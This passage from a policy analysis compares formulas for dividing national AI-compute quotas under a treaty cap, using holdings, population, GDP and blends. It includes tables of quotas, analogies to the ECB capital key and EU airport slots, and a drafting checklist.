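|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72% | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 52% | 10.3 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 38% | 7.6 | 31.5 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 25% | 4.9 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 4% | 0.84 | 14.4 |

With a fixed cap, the United States would have to cut its stock by 1.36 million H100e a year. About three-quarters of the American chips in the example date from 2025, so if chips last five years, only 3.7 million would wear out in the first four years. By then the quota would have fallen by 5.4 million, and owners would have to switch off 1.7 million chips that still worked. If equal numbers wore out each year, American companies could meet the whole schedule just by replacing fewer of them.

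Under the growing cap, the American quota climbs to about 36 million in year 7 and then drops by 60% in three years. A government could benefit from the early increases and leave the treaty before the cuts began. The parties could avoid this by cutting the American share by the same percentage each year (about 25%) instead of the same number of percentage points. The American quota would then stay at 14.4 million, and all the growth would go to other countries.

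### Holdings for the old stock, another rule for new room

The parties could also leave the existing stock where it is and apply another criterion only to the room that a higher cap creates. If H is the existing stock and C the new cap,

quota of country *i* = *Hᵢ* + *pᵢ* × (C − H)

Nobody has to retire a chip. Dividing by C shows that this is the formula of Raupach and colleagues again, with

*w* = 1 − H / C

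so the growth of the cap sets the weight. With a stock of 20 million, the American share reaches one half when the cap reaches 29.6 million, and at 40 million it is 38%. The United States would then have 15.2 million H100e, China 5.4 million and India and Africa about 3.8 million each. If GDP at market rates divided the new room instead, the American share would fall to one half only at 38 million.

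Under this design, the United States would give up growth it would otherwise have had. American buyers took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, but would get only 4% of the new room under the cap if it were divided by population, or 26% if it were divided by GDP. Countries that receive the room would have to buy chips to use it, which would cost Africa up to $113 billion, or 3.8% of its annual GDP.

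Crowded EU airports already allocate landing slots this way. An airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time keeps it for the next season, and half of the slots that become free go first to newcomers. Few slots become free at the busiest airports, so newcomers have often had to buy them. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair at Heathrow in 2016.

A compute treaty could avoid a shortage of free quota because chips wear out. Suppose that each year a fifth of every country's quota returned to a common pool, which the parties then divided by population. Under a fixed cap of 20 million, the American share would fall below half in the second year. That is much faster than the ten-year convergence, so the parties would need to specify in the treaty whether a country that replaces a worn-out chip keeps the quota for it or returns that quota to the pool.

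It also needs an accurate count of the old stock. Liang (2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, operating or under construction in July 2026, total about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of deployed compute. This implies a world stock of about 44 million, while growth rates from Epoch AI's data suggest about 31 million in mid-2026. Sites under construction may explain some of the difference. A cap of 50 million would leave room for 19 million new H100e on the lower estimate and 6 million on the higher one. If the United States held the same share of the old stock in both cases, it would get 46% of the cap on the lower estimate and 64% on the higher one.

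### Floors and ceilings

A treaty can also directly set a minimum and maximum for the share a formula gives each country. In the European Parliament, no member state has fewer than 6 seats or more than 96, so Malta has one seat for about every 95,000 people and Germany has one for almost 900,000.

Suppose no party may have more than half of the cap and every party gets at least 300 H100e per million people. Between these limits, quotas follow holdings:

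quota = the smaller of the ceiling and (the larger of the floor and *k* × *Hᵢ*)

Negotiators have to find the *k* that makes all the quotas add up to the cap. The ceiling takes 4.4 million H100e from the United States. India and Africa need 684,000 of that to reach their floors, which leaves 3.7 million for the other parties, which together hold 5.4 million. So *k* = 1 + 3.7 / 5.4, or about 1.69.

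China gets 3.38 million H100e. The United States has the same 10 million as under the blend with population, but China gains about three times as much (1.38 million instead of 470,000). The rule for distributing the leftover compute would determine China's gain, though the treaty text would mention only a ceiling and a floor. If the parties divided the whole 4.4 million by population among all countries except the United States, China would gain 790,000, and India and Africa would already be above their floors.

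The ceiling also changes the incentive to stockpile. The United States would gain no quota by adding a chip, but China would gain 1.06 H100e, compared with 0.90 under a plain holdings rule, because its share of the leftovers would also grow.

The effect of floors and ceilings depends on who counts as a party. Under the ECB formula, the EU gets the same share whether it signs as one party or its 27 members sign separately, because the members' shares add up to the bloc's. But a ceiling can limit the bloc even if each member alone would be under it.

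### All the formulas side by side

The table gives quotas in millions of H100e. The cap is 20 million except in the last two rows, where it is 40 million and the existing stock is still 20 million. "To retire" is the total for all parties. The row for the United Nations scale uses the rates at which members pay their dues.

| Formula | United States | China | EU | UK | Japan | India | Gulf states | Africa | Rest of the world | To retire | Fill rate |
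|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 14.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.58 | 0 | 100% |
| Population | 0.84 | 3.44 | 1.09 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 3.56 | 0.15 | 3.77 | 6.68 | 13.94 | 30% |
| Equal for 193 states | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 5.60 | 10.47 | 16.68 | 17% |
| GDP, market rates | 5.22 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 4.83 | 9.18 | 54% |
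| GDP, PPP | 2.96 | 3.96 | 2.84 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 5.93 | 11.44 | 43% |
| UN scale | 4.40 | 4.00 | 4.44 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 4.05 | 10.00 | 50% |
| Adapted IMF formula | 6.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 5.08 | 8.32 | 58% |
| Holdings and population, *w* = 0.32 | 10.00 | 2.47 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 4.53 | 77% |
| Holdings and population, *w* = 0.5 | 7.62 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 1.89 | 4.13 | 6.97 | 65% |
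| Population and GDP, half each | 3.03 | 3.38 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 2.13 | 0.28 | 2.14 | 5.76 | 11.49 | 43% |
| One-third each: holdings, population, GDP | 6.82 | 2.92 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 1.49 | 0.32 | 1.43 | 4.36 | 7.66 | 62% |
| Holdings with floor and ceiling | 10.00 | 3.38 | 1.35 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 2.67 | 4.40 | 78% |
| New room by population, cap 40 | 15.24 | 5.44 | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 0.55 | 3.79 | 8.26 | 0 | 50% |
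| New room by GDP, cap 40 | 19.62 | 5.31 | 4.40 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 6.41 | 0 | 50% |

In the rows with a cap of 20 million, the fill rate is almost always 28% plus the American share. The other parties hold 28% of the stock and can usually keep all of it, so whatever the criteria, every point of share that the United States loses is a point of the cap that nobody can use on the first day. With a cap of 40 million, the fill rate could not exceed 50% under any formula, because only half of the permitted chips exist.

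The United States does best, by a wide margin, when quotas follow existing holdings. At a cap of 20 million, China does best under the UN scale and GDP at PPP, which give it almost the same quota. The EU, Britain and Japan do best under the UN scale, but few poor countries would sign up to it because its rates would penalise them so heavily. The next best option for the EU, Britain and Japan is GDP at market rates. India does best under population. Africa and the rest of the world do best with equal quotas per state, followed by population. The Gulf states do best under the floor and ceiling, because they get part of what the United States gives up.

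Britain, Japan and the Gulf states lose under any blend of holdings and population. They would probably side with Washington against it, though they hold only 5% of the stock. A clause letting any party with under 5% of world compute keep what it has would take only 125,000 H100e from the other parties at *w* = 0.32, and is probably worth including.

### Changes of baseline, definition and membership

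The next table shows which weights in a blend of holdings and population would give the United States half of the cap under different assumptions, and what quota China would then get.

| Assumption | US share of holdings | *w* for an American half | China's quota (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 72% | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| Baseline at the end of 2024 | 62% | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| Baseline at the end of 2026 | 74% | 0.34 | 2.5 |
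| Chips counted by owner | 71% | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| Known clusters only | 75% | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| Smuggled chips left out | 74% | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| United States and China only, cap of 16.4 million | 88% | 0.55 | 8.2 |

The baseline rows assume that China's share of holdings stays at 10%. The cluster figures, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put China's share at 15%.

**Baseline year.** A later baseline requires a larger population weight to hold the United States to half of the cap. If negotiators fixed *w* at 0.32, the American share would be 43% with a baseline at the end of 2024 and 51% with one at the end of 2026. An earlier baseline would also lower the American share if compute were counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners had 63% of world compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Formulas that leave out holdings give the same quotas whatever the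 baseline, but the number of chips to retire still depends on the stock when the cap takes effect.

**Definition of holdings.** The definition matters little for the American share. The Brussels think tank Bruegel gives the highest estimate, around 78% for the United States and about 5% for the EU in 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026). Even with that estimate, *w* only has to rise to 0.38. The definition matters much more for China's quota, which ranges from 1.8 to 3.2 million H100e. Counting emissions where goods are consumed instead of where they are made lowers China's emissions by up to 20%, but Raupach and colleagues found that this hardly changed their results. Counting chips by owner instead of location halves China's holdings.

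Excluding smuggled chips from the baseline has a smaller effect than the dispute over them suggests. With *w* = 0.32 and 660,000 smuggled chips excluded, China's quota would be 2.05 million H100e, enough to cover the 2 million it holds, including the smuggled ones. Washington could therefore refuse to reward smuggling without forcing Beijing to give up any chips. The quota would fall short at the top of the estimated range, where Epoch AI reckons that most of China's compute was smuggled. China would then hold about 2.8 million H100e and have a quota of only 2 million.

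**Membership.** Under a single criterion, the ratio between two countries' quotas doesn't depend on who else signs. With GDP at market rates, the United States gets 1.6 times as much as China whether the treaty has two members or 193. Under a blend, the ratio does depend on who signs. With *w* = one-third, the United States would get four times as much as China in a worldwide treaty but less than twice as much in a treaty between the two. This is because the part of the cap divided by population goes mostly to India, Africa and others in the worldwide treaty, while 80% of it goes to China in the two-party treaty.

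If the two governments signed first and the rest of the world joined later on the same formula, China's quota would fall from 5.7 million H100e to 2.5 million, even though the cap would rise to include the newcomers' chips. China would therefore have a strong reason to keep other countries out. The parties could protect early members by giving newcomers quota only from an increase in the cap, but the formula would no longer treat all members alike.

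The ECB's capital key shows the same effect in the other direction. When Britain left the EU in 2020, the Bank of England's 14.3% was removed from the key and every other share rose by about a sixth. Germany's went from 18.4% to 21.4% without any change in its economy. The remaining members' costs rose along with their shares, whereas a government that refused to join a compute treaty would only leave the others with larger quotas.

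Some results hold under every variation. The United States must retire chips under any formula except pure holdings or new room, unless the cap is well above the present stock. China can keep all its chips under both GDP rules and the population rule as long as its share of world compute is below about 16%. At a given American share, the fill rate depends very little on which other criteria the formula uses. China's quota, however, is the least reliable number in the comparison, and a treaty between the United States and China would depend on it.

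### How negotiators choose weights

Official formulas mostly use round weights. Germany's federal states share the costs of joint research institutes by the Königstein key, which gives tax revenue a weight of two-thirds and population one-third. In 2015 the European Commission proposed dividing asylum seekers among EU countries by a key that weighted population at 40%, GDP at 40%, past asylum applications at 10% and unemployment at 10%. A round weight suggests that nobody adjusted it to favour one country, though nobody can derive a figure like 40% from a theory of fairness.

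The asylum key also shows that a reasonable formula is not enough to make countries comply. Four governments voted against relocating 120,000 people but were outvoted, and Hungary and Poland took nobody. Member states relocated fewer than 35,000 of the 160,000 people originally planned.

Climate researchers face a similar choice. The preprint *Fair National Greenhouse Gas Reduction Targets Under Multiple Equity Perspectives* describes studies that apply one approach consistently to all countries. Some approaches use a single principle, while others, such as the Civil Society Equity Review, combine several, including responsibility and capability. Governments can use such research to see what each principle implies, but choosing the weights remains a political decision.

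For compute, the range of possible weights would probably depend on what terms each side would refuse. Suppose the United States insisted on at least three times China's quota. In the blend of holdings and population, *w* could then be no higher than 0.47. If India refused to sign for less than 10% of the cap, *w* would have to be at least 0.54. No weight satisfies both demands, so the parties would have to change the criteria, raise the cap or offer India something else, such as money or guaranteed access to AI services.

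Negotiators can also start from a division they have already agreed and look for weights that produce it, as the American Treasury did for the first IMF quotas. Suppose the deal was 50% for the United States and 15% for China, and the criteria were holdings, population and GDP at market rates. The only weights that fit are 16% on holdings, 159% on GDP and minus 75% on population, so every extra inhabitant would reduce a country's quota. A negative weight is an obvious sign that the formula doesn't support the deal, but adding a fourth criterion might well make all the weights positive and hide the problem.

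A formula fitted to shares that countries have already agreed on can look fair at signing and cause problems later. It reproduces those shares only with the data used to fit it, so the first update may produce shares that no one accepted. It can also give odd results for countries that weren't part of the negotiations. And once governments know how the weights were chosen, any government that dislikes its share has a reason to reopen them, since no principle justifies them.

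Very precise weights suggest that someone chose them to get a particular result, and they bring little benefit. The weight that gives the United States exactly half of the cap is 0.3246. Rounding it to one-third would lower the American quota from 10 million H100e to 9.88 million, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

### Drafting and checking a blend

1. Agree on the members, the cap, the unit and a past baseline date before discussing weights. Write down what happens to quotas when a country joins or leaves.
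2. Give each criterion one stated purpose, such as protecting investment or meeting need, and drop any criterion without one. Three are usually enough.
3. Choose round weights before anybody calculates national quotas, and publish the reasons.
4. Calculate each country's quota, the chips it must retire and the fill rate, without lumping countries together in groups such as "Africa".
5. Repeat the calculation with an earlier baseline, with chips counted by owner, without smuggled chips, and without the largest country that might refuse to sign. List every country whose quota changes by more than a tenth.
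6. Apply the formula to countries that took no part in the talks, and split and merge some parties to see whether they gain by it.
7. If the result is still unacceptable to a country the treaty needs, write an open exception, such as a ceiling, a floor or a transition period with an end date. Keep the weights as they are.
8. Run the formula on forecasts for five and ten years ahead, and set the dates on which the parties will update the data and may change the weights.
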